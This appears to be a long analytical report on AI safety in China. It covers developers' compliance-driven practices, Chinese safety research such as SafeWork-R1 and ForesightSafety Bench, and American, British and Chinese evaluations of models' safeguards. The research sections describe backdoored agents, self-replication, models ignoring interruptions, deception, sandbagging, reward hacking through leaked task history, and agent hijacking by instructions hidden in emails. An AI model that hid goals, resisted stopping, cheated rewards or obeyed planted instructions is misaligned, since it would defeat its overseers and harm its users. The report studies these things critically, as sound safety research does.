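Interviews that Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues published after WAIC 2026 suggest that companies disclose little about safety because they do little safety work. Graylin found that developers mostly treat safety as compliance and already considered the government's rules burdensome. They gave little attention to misuse of AI for weapons and even less to loss of control.

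Graylin does not name his contacts or say how many there were, so nobody can check how well they represent the industry. But their account fits the Chinese reporting on ByteDance, which also describes safety as mostly a compliance matter until recently. It is harder to square with the commitments, in which most of the big developers promised to "vigorously advance" frontier safety research. Some laboratories may do more than Graylin heard about, and ByteDance announced its department three months after his visit. Still, if a company has published neither a framework nor test results, the interviews are better evidence of what it does than its signature on a pledge.

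### Do chip controls reduce safety testing?

Graylin's contacts blamed American chip controls for some of the corners laboratories cut on safety. Several argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese companies have more computing power.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese founders who think the chip shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. Graylin's contacts described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes time that engineers could otherwise spend on tests. But Graylin concluded that the shortage had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis", partly because companies rent foreign chips abroad.

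Testing a finished model takes surprisingly little computing power. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. Suppose DeepSeek gave its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, 1,000 long agent tasks. It runs each task ten times and uses a million tokens per attempt, or 10 billion tokens in all:

2 × 37 billion × 10 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations

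Training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 4,500 times as many as the tests would need. Even if chips ran the tests a tenth as efficiently as training, all the tests together would use about 0.2% as much chip time. A chip shortage is therefore a poor excuse for skipping basic tests before a release.

A shortage of computing power is a better excuse for neglecting safety work other than testing. Researchers who want to compare ways of making a model safer may have to train many versions of it. Monitoring costs money every day. Using a second model, a tenth of the size, to screen everything that passes through a chatbot adds about a tenth to the computing cost of running the service. The shortage could also affect testing indirectly, if a laboratory that has fallen behind rushes its next release.

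Companies with plenty of chips do not necessarily do better. Neither xAI nor Mistral is subject to the controls, and both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba in the index. The four leading American developers weakened their pledges to pause while they had access to the world's best chips. ByteDance created its department while the controls were in place. Publishing a framework, protecting whistleblowers and saying who can stop a release do not require chips.

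Chinese companies' most frequent request to Graylin was that Washington take them off its sanctions and export-control lists. He does not report that any of them offered to devote extra computing power to safety.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations takes the opposite view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only "maximum pressure" through export controls, alongside a narrow dialogue, can change its calculations. But pressure on the government does not give a laboratory a reason to test the model it already has, although more chips would help Chinese companies build more capable models, which would need more testing. Graylin thinks the controls impose real costs, but that tightening them helps less and less as companies adapt.

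Chinese developers could make their case much stronger by publishing how much computing power their safety teams asked for, how much they received, and which tests they had to drop.

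## Safety research papers from China

Chinese developers disclose little about the safety of their models, but researchers in China publish a growing number of papers on AI safety. Most work at universities and state-backed laboratories. Their papers are easier to judge than a company's pledge because other people can check the methods and results.

### How many papers

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 safety papers a month in the half-year to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The 2026 edition counts around 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The newer figures are for single months, which a conference deadline can inflate, but output has probably at least tripled in two years.

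Concordia's 2024 count included published papers and preprints on frontier models, mostly large models or AI for science, if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The frontier-model requirement excludes many safety papers on smaller models. It may also exaggerate the growth, because if a professor switched from studying attacks on small image classifiers to studying attacks on chatbots, only the later papers would count.

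Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so its figures cannot show whether China is ahead of the United States or Europe. A ranking would require counting papers from all three in the same way, and the order could depend on the measure. Suppose one country publishes 600 safety papers a year out of 60,000 AI papers, and another publishes 500 out of 25,000. The first publishes more safety papers, but they make up 1% of its AI papers, compared with 2% for the second. The second country could also lead on a third measure, the number of most-cited papers.

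### Who writes them

Concordia identifies the leading groups from the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its members was among those names on at least three papers in the collection, and eleven groups did. The 2026 edition lists 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

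| Where | Examples of groups | Examples of their work |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Tianjin | Attacks on models through images; alignment; safe use of tools; tests for power-seeking |
| State-backed laboratories and institutes | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing, CAICT | SafeWork; ForesightSafety Bench; a patch for the agent OpenClaw |
| Companies | ByteDance, Ant Group, Tencent's WeChat, Microsoft Research Asia | Making models forget dangerous or private information; agent security; misuse of AI in chemistry |

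The 2024 list includes groups that are only loosely Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the ByteDance researchers who did the safety work were based in the United States. Company staff often publish with universities. Ant Group worked with Tsinghua on a security framework for the OpenClaw agent, and CAICT worked with researchers from two universities to disclose and patch a flaw in the agent, according to Concordia AI.

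Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. This suggests that able researchers lead the work, although they may have earned this recognition in other areas of computer science.

Universities and public institutes dominate Chinese AI research overall, while company researchers in the United States work across a wider range of subjects, according to an index described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). This matters for safety because professors rarely control how a company trains its models. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that each of the main Chinese developers has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They run a safety training community in China and are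 seeking donations, which gives them some reason to stress the shortage. However, many of their students work at these developers.

Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent researchers have "basically no money", because Chinese philanthropy is limited and there are few established full-time jobs. EconoTimes found no figures on how much support they receive.

### SafeWork-R1: training a model to be safer

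The Shanghai AI Laboratory's SafeWork programme is an attempt to put its director's AI-45° law, under which safety should rise as fast as capability, into practice. Its main result so far is a model, which the laboratory describes in *SafeWork-R1* (2025). The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight Alibaba model that reads text and images, and trained it further in four stages:

1. The model learned from worked examples to reason at length before answering.
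2. It practised on a mixture of tasks while automatic graders scored its answers for safety, values, knowledge and general ability. Training made high-scoring answers more likely.
3. The team trained it to reason more briefly, without losing accuracy or safety.
4. It learned to use a search engine and to judge how confident it should be in an answer.

The safety grader is a small AI model. The team had people sort other models' responses into six classes, such as "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal", and trained the grader on the results. Without the class for unnecessary refusals, a model could score well by refusing everything. The values grader was trained on about 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of situation.

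| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4% | 89.2% |
| Ordinary requests answered, from one of the four | 91.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmless answers in a Chinese-language values test | 39.1% | 65.3% |
| Moral response test | 75.7% | 70.9% |
| Average of five general tests | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Harmless responses in multi-turn attacks | 60.6% | 90.2% |
| Wrong answers given with confidence when searching (lower is better) | 43% | 8% |

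The model's large gain on safety did not come from refusing more ordinary requests. On the four safety tests, it also beat two leading American models of the time, GPT-4.1 (84.1%) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3%). Its main loss in the table was almost five points on moral responses.

The rise in general ability is weaker evidence for the 45° law than it looks, because the original Qwen model lacked the same training in long reasoning, which tends to raise scores in mathematics and science. SafeWork-R1's largest gain, nearly 20 points, was on a set of olympiad problems. To test whether safety training itself helped, the team would need to compare SafeWork-R1 with a copy that had the reasoning training but no safety rewards.

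The results for attacks have a different weakness. The team decided which responses were harmless using the same safety grader it had designed to guide the training. A model trained this way can learn to give harmful responses that the grader misses. The researchers reported that when they read some of the conversations themselves, they found answers with harmful content that the grader had not scored as very harmful.

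The laboratory uses "safety" broadly, to include values and trustworthiness. Its researchers also created FLAMES, a Chinese-language values test that covers both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. GPT-4.1 scored 33% on it and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17%. A Western company might not consider all of that shortfall a safety problem. The four main safety tests do not emphasize Chinese values but, like FLAMES, they do not measure whether a model would deceive its developers or resist being switched off.

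The method is expensive because it needs human labellers, three graders and software that the laboratory built for training on about a thousand chips. A state-backed laboratory can afford this more easily than most universities. The team applied the method to three other models, including one from DeepSeek's R1 family, so it does not depend on a single starting model.

### ForesightSafety Bench: testing a wide range of dangers

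Zeng Yi's group instead looked for where existing models fail. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) divides AI safety into 94 kinds of risk. The basic ones include privacy, hate and help with crime. The more advanced ones include robots, scientific misuse, and catastrophic and existential risks. Others are specific to industries such as health care and finance. The team tested 22 Chinese and Western models and used five methods of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

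Little of the benchmark concerns politics. Of the 30 basic content risks, one is "historical or political distortion" and another covers terrorism and national security. CAC's filing standard gives political content far more weight and leaves out loss of control, so Zeng's team evidently thinks about safety differently from the regulator.

Most models refused harmful requests when asked directly, but they differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks. The last column of these selected results shows how often a model continued after a person told it to stop.

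| Model | Harmful answers, asked directly | Harmful answers, after jailbreaks | Ignored an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3% | 9.6% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 3.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3% | 30.5% | 40% |

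Anthropic's Claude models were the safest overall, but not every American model was safer than the Chinese ones. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better than Google's and Meta's models in all the conditions shown except direct requests, where the differences were small.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, was much less safe than the standard model. Tong and colleagues see this as support for a trade-off between performance and safety. SafeWork-R1 seems to be evidence against such a trade-off, since it became safer and better at reasoning at once. The two findings are consistent if reasoning training weakens a model's safeguards unless the developer trains for safety at the same time. DeepSeek may simply have given Speciale less safety training, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

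The team created its own interruption test because no standard test existed for long tasks. GPT-5.2 also failed it every time. The researchers call this "goal fixation", which would be dangerous in an agent with access to a company's files. But the three models that ignored every interruption may instead have misunderstood the format of the command. The figures for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max are given as 0.09 and 0.11 in a column of percentages, but probably mean 9% and 11%.

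Some of the other measurements are less convincing. The team used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to test whether people can supervise an agent on difficult work, but a model that gets a chemistry question wrong has not necessarily escaped supervision. Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, had a failure rate of 20%, while every newer model listed had a rate above 74%, so the test is probably measuring something else. On direct questions about dangerous science, models that differed greatly on other tests all gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. The choice of questions, or the AI model that judged the answers, may explain much of this similarity.

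The small number of questions also limits the precision of the scores. In the basic content tests, most subject scores differ by multiples of two percentage points, which implies about 50 questions per subject, so a single answer could account for a two-point difference between two models. The team has published the benchmark, so other researchers can add questions and repeat the tests.

### Agents, self-replication and deception

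Chinese researchers began working on agents well before OpenClaw made agents a political issue. By spring 2024, a team from Peking University and WeChat had shown how to plant a backdoor in an agent, a hidden instruction that takes effect only in certain circumstances. For example, a shopping agent could behave normally until a customer asked for trainers, and then always buy one brand. The attacks worked well on agents that shopped online or used other software tools. Fudan researchers tested whether models stay safe when they learn to use tools.

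Several Chinese teams have studied self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself elsewhere and runs the copy. Broadly, the researchers give an agent access to a computer and check whether a working copy appears. Zeng's group includes self-replication among the catastrophic risks, and Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* covered a paper that tried to quantify the risk.

The significance of a successful copy depends on the experiment's set-up. Copying files and starting a program are ordinary tasks for a coding agent. If the researchers told the agent to copy itself, gave it the model's files and left the computer unprotected, they measured its skill with computers. The result would be much more worrying if the agent copied itself unasked or broke through security to do it. A copy also needs expensive chips, and somebody would usually notice the expense. A high success rate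 in a laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of how likely a model is to escape, though it shows that a lack of technical skill would not stop it.

Tests for deception have a similar problem. Tong and colleagues report that models bluffed opponents in strategic games without being told to. Bluffing is good play in many games, so this is only weak evidence that a model would deceive its developers. Tests in which a model could gain by misleading its developers are more relevant.

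Alignment papers, the largest category in Concordia's 2024 collection, address how to prevent such behaviour. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University worked on ways for a weaker model to correct a stronger one. If that works, people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves, a goal called superalignment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covered further Chinese papers on the subject.

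### What Chinese researchers study less

Interpretability was the clearest gap in Chinese safety research in 2024. Studying a model's internal workings could help researchers detect deceptive models. Concordia found far fewer Chinese papers on interpretability than on alignment or attacks, partly because it didn't count work on small models, which included much of the Chinese interpretability research. One exception came from Peking University, where researchers could tell from a model's internal activity whether it represented a story character as believing something.

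The SafeWork team also did interpretability work, measuring how much a model's internal state at each word revealed about a safe reference answer. The amount jumped at words such as "remember" and "avoid", and safety training made such words more common at these points. The team takes this as a sign that the model has absorbed safety into its reasoning, but the measurement shows only that the words and the internal signals occur together. To show that the signals cause safer answers, the researchers would have to suppress them and see whether the answers became less safe.

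Anthropic and Google DeepMind have for years had teams that study the inner workings of their own models. Chinese academics can examine open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, but without the training data and the versions saved during training, they would struggle to find out when a dangerous behavior began. The gap seems to be closing, and AI Safety in China included interpretability papers in its spring 2026 selection of Chinese research.

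Western researchers have also developed methods for using a model safely even if it might be working against its developers, such as having a second model monitor it. None of the notable papers in Concordia's 2024 survey covered this subject, though it was new at the time. The Chinese work was stronger on jailbreaks, watermarks and benchmarks. These subjects suit universities because a small team can study them with a finished model. The research is also useful for meeting Chinese rules on content and labelling.

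Chinese safety papers cover mostly the same subjects as those from abroad. Tong and colleagues took their categories for agents from earlier work at DeepMind, and Concordia sorted its papers with a scheme based on the work of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. According to Caixin's account of AI research in general, scientists in mainland China concentrate most on fashionable subjects, so safety research there may overlook dangers that are not yet fashionable.

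### From papers to products

These papers are good evidence of skill and interest, but poor evidence of what Chinese companies do to the models they release. The SafeWork team improved a model that Alibaba had already published, and anyone can still download the original. The paper does not show that Alibaba used the method in later versions of Qwen.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found results for 31 models, and that only nine of these had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. Nine companies could hardly have produced 857 flagship models in that time, so the total must include many minor versions,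 which may not need separate tests. Companies may also have tested models privately. But the number of safety papers rose during the same years, and most of that work evidently did not lead to a published test of a product.

Some of the researchers have links to the companies. *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) covered a report by Alibaba on its own alignment measures, attacks on its models and tools for screening content. In November 2026, DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess one of its models. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. If "0813" refers to 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after that version of the model.

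CMLKevin and Sun want to work earlier, on the practice tasks that companies use to train agents. Many of these tasks come from outside suppliers and have faults that let a model earn a reward without doing the work. When Xiaomi published the tasks for its MiMo v2.6 model, two-thirds of them leaked information through the code's change history. A model that learns to look there earns the full reward by cheating, and may also cheat when it works for customers. Laboratory employees told CMLKevin and Sun that their companies assign too few people to this problem because project leaders want senior researchers to work on making models more capable.

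## Safety tests of Chinese and Western models

Testers in China, the United States and Britain have each tested models from several countries on the same tasks, and their results agree more than the politics would suggest. Chinese and American testers both rate the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models highly, and both found signs in 2026 that protection against misuse was improving. Their disagreements often arise because they chose different tasks, or because one tested a bare model and the other a finished product.

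### Green, yellow and red zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework at WAIC in 2025. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts severe risks into four domains: misuse by outsiders, loss of control, accidents in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks, which arise when AI spreads faster than institutions can adapt. The laboratory runs tests in seven areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI agents, but none of them belongs to the accident domain.

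The framework bases its red and yellow lines on where people would use a model, who or what would cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. A red line is an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario in which these three elements come together and could contribute to that outcome.

A model that can find mistakes in a virologist's laboratory procedure might cross the yellow line if it is open to anyone through a public website, because a person with some training who wants to cause an outbreak could use it. That scenario is much less likely if the developer gives access only to a few vetted hospitals, even though the model has the same ability.

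The lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can put a green model into ordinary use as long as it keeps monitoring the risks. For a yellow model, it should strengthen the safeguards and control deployment. For a red model, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

This advice is hard to follow for open-weight models, because a developer cannot control deployment once the parameters are public. The developer would have to know that its model was yellow before releasing it, but the laboratory usually tests other companies' models after release.

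### The laboratory's results in 2025 and 2026

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and ten were Western, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Thirteen of the 18 were open-weight. In a 2026 paper with the same title, Liu, Yu and colleagues updated five of the seven risk areas with 13 newer models available by 31 January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, and five were American, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

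| Area | What the 2025 tests measured | Result in July 2025 | What the February 2026 edition added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into practice servers; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All models green | 17 more complex scenarios |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; dangerous knowledge; refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
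| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly on tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little bad training data made models dishonest in other subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to follow the intended one | All models green | Agents picked up unsafe habits as they gained memories and tools |
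| Self-replication | Copying the model and its software to another machine and running the copy | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Scenarios with scarce resources and threats of shutdown |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned | No update |

No model crossed a red line in 2025, but this is reassuring only in the areas where the laboratory could reach a firm verdict, which did not include biology and chemistry. A model may know a lot about pathogens and still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work. The researchers said they could not claim more without detailed threat modelling, which studies who might attempt an attack and where they would get stuck.

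The laboratory's task for uncontrolled AI research tested whether models secretly pursue a goal of their own during development. It did not test whether they can improve themselves, the risk Zheng Nanning warned about at WAIC in 2025. A green result is therefore reassuring about deception, but it does not show whether a model could speed up the design of its successor.

The cyber result went out of date fastest. In the February 2026 edition, models solved easy and medium puzzles that required breaking into a server to find a hidden piece of text. They consistently failed puzzles that required long planning, and they seldom found another approach when their first one failed. Five months later, British and American testers watched a Chinese model, Kimi K3, complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A green label may therefore not apply a few months later, especially to a newer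 model from the same developer.

Liu and colleagues also studied how models go wrong after training. They found that a model became dishonest in unrelated subjects if only 1–5% of the examples used to adjust it were faulty. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own customers could easily let that many bad examples through. Removing some of the faulty examples improved honesty only slightly. For agents that build up their own memories and tools, written safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". The researchers found no clear sign that OpenClaw agents became less safe by reading one another's posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

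Models trained with a new method changed their opinions up to 62% less when manipulated, without becoming less capable. But the experiment measured how well one model resists manipulation by another, and a model that is hard to persuade may still be very good at persuading people.

In 2025, safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were already falling gradually from one generation of models to the next. Under the laboratory's own 45° law, safety should rise as fast as capability, and developers were well short of this standard in these areas.

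### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models periodically and publishes the trends. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The report assessed cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives each model a capability score and a safety score, which measures how reliably the model refuses harmful requests or behaves honestly. It combines the two scores into a risk index.

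A simplified calculation shows how such an index behaves. Suppose the index is the capability score multiplied by the fraction of the safety score that a model fails to earn. (This is an illustration, not Concordia's own formula.) A model with 60 points for capability and 70 out of 100 for safety would get:

60 × (1 − 0.70) = 18

Its successor scores 80 for capability and the same 70 for safety:

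80 × (1 − 0.70) = 24

The risk index has risen by a third, even though the new model refuses as often as the old one. To bring the index back to 18, the developer would have to raise the safety score to 77.5. A weak model with almost no safeguards could also have an index of 18, with a capability score of 20 and a safety score of 10, so it helps to look at both scores as well as the index.

In the year before Concordia's first report, models trained to reason at length were far more capable than others but about equally safe, and the highest recorded risk index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

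The differences between developers did not follow national borders. The GPT and Claude families had low indices in every area. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Grok, from the American company xAI, became much riskier for loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan for biology.

In biology, too, Concordia found some of the largest gaps between models' abilities and their refusal of harmful requests. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Yet 35% of the models refused fewer than half of the questions in one set of harmful biological questions. Concordia's results and the Shanghai laboratory's uncertain conclusion support each other here, although the two organisations wrote the framework together and so are not fully independent.

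In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of the year, while safety from loss of control had stagnated. A likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can collect such requests, reward refusals and see the result in the next test. Examples of a model misleading its developers are harder to collect, and a model may learn to avoid only the lies that graders catch.

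The loss-of-control results also rest on weaker measurements. Concordia's first report used honesty as an early warning sign of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But a model that tells a user something false under pressure has not necessarily tried to escape anyone's control, so a lack of progress on this test is only indirect evidence about loss of control. It is still worrying because it shows that developers have not solved honesty.

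Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. It announced in its August update that risk indices had risen severalfold, much more than the 17–50% in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable agents could explain some of the increase, but so could new tests or a new scale in version 2.0. The comparison is sound only if Concordia rescored the older models using the new method.

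### American and British tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the American federal testing body, published four evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, followed by a fifth with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most detailed is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Published | Chinese models | Size of the test | Capability | Safeguards or censorship |
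|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less in other languages |
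| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine capability benchmarks | About eight months behind | None reported |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguard tests | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 exploit tasks and ten attacks on a simulated network | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading American models | Did not prevent cyberattack tasks |

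The first evaluation contains the worst results for a Chinese developer. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

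To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale, so that a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek's V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, V4 Pro succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so the score doesn't show whether a model is good at mathematics but poor at hacking.

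CAISI converts these scores into a time gap by finding the American model closest in ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. UK AISI looked only at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a smaller gap. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

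The two governments' results for GLM-5.2 are almost identical. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 narrow cyber tests, UK AISI found the model closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. On CAISI's cyber benchmarks, it was also closest to Opus 4.6. On longer attacks, which combine many skills, GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

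A gap of a few months can still be large, because the best models are improving so quickly. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and tests whether it can build an attack from it. In July 2026, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

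The simulated company network, a test called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two American models finished in six and seven of theirs. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

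CAICT's 2025 ratings of 15 Chinese coding models are much harder to compare with these results. They covered no Western models, and without the models' names, readers cannot check the ratings against CAISI's results.

### Three verdicts on GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Within weeks, tests of its safeguards had produced very different results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that, in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, the model refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious cyber requests, even after a jailbreak, but never refused in another set of cyber tasks.

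The type of task explains most of this. For its refusal test, CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests that each clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 usually refused them. In ten longer tasks from ExploitBench, the model worked as an agent to build an attack from a known flaw, with no criminal purpose stated. Security researchers do similar work every day. GLM-5.2 never refused these tasks, which matches SaferAI's result.

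A criminal would presumably not announce a criminal purpose either, so the agent test is the better guide to misuse. But a model that refused all such work would be useless to the people who repair browsers. Developers can try to tell the two groups apart by checking who their customers are, but nobody can do this for a model that runs on a stranger's computer.

The biology results were less ambiguous. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American models, and its answers had more relevant detail than the American models' answers. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would therefore count as a failed safeguard, though it might not help anyone.

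GLM-5.2's best results came from the hijacking tests. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. These results are considerably better than DeepSeek's nine months earlier, and they fit Concordia's finding that protection against misuse improved in early 2026. However, CAISI ran the automated attacks on only one kind of malicious task, with five repetitions.

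An August 2026 article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". It cited a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. The example is strong, but "consistently" does not fit the results CAISI had published a month earlier for GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking far better than the DeepSeek model.

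### Bare models and finished products

Developers train chatbot models to refuse some requests, and may add separate filters that check users' prompts and the models' replies. CAISI tested American models with both safeguards, as the public gets them. It downloaded GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 and ran them on its own servers without adding filters, as a company hosting the models itself might.

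This comparison is fair for a US bank that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but less fair as a judgment of how careful Z.ai is, because the company may filter what users type into its own service. CAISI warns that tests of the developers' own services could give different results, particularly on safeguards. Z.ai's service would almost certainly be more restrictive for users in China, because the CAC requires providers to block keywords.

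The same set-up, though, understates how easily a determined attacker could misuse the open-weight models, because such a person would first remove the trained refusals. CAISI did not test models altered in this way, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily the models can be misused. A good refusal score for an open model therefore indicates protection only against casual users.

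For capability tests CAISI did roughly the opposite. It switched off the American models' outer filters to find out how much they could do, which also made them look more capable in cyberattacks than the versions on sale. Each choice makes sense separately, but a reader who combines the results could wrongly conclude that the American models on sale are both as capable as the unfiltered versions and as safe as the filtered ones.

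Even small differences in set-up affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint test two weeks later. On three mathematics tests, CAISI's scores for the model would have been 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The gap is much larger on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The best score of any model in Concordia's first report was 40, while CAISI measured 73.5% for GPT-5, which Concordia also tracked. Testers can allow a model more steps, more computing time or better tools, any of which could explain such a gap.

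CAISI, the British institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all use the program Inspect, so software, at least, is no obstacle to a direct comparison. The three bodies could agree on one model, one set of tasks and one computing budget, run the tests separately and compare the scores. Any remaining difference in scores would be hard to attribute to the set-up.

### What each tester has to gain

CAISI's evaluations began as part of a contest with China. In its AI Action Plan, Donald Trump's administration had told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models. When the first results appeared, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they compared "American vs. adversary AI" and showed that "American AI dominates". Officials who want to sell American models abroad benefit from a report that Chinese models are unsafe.

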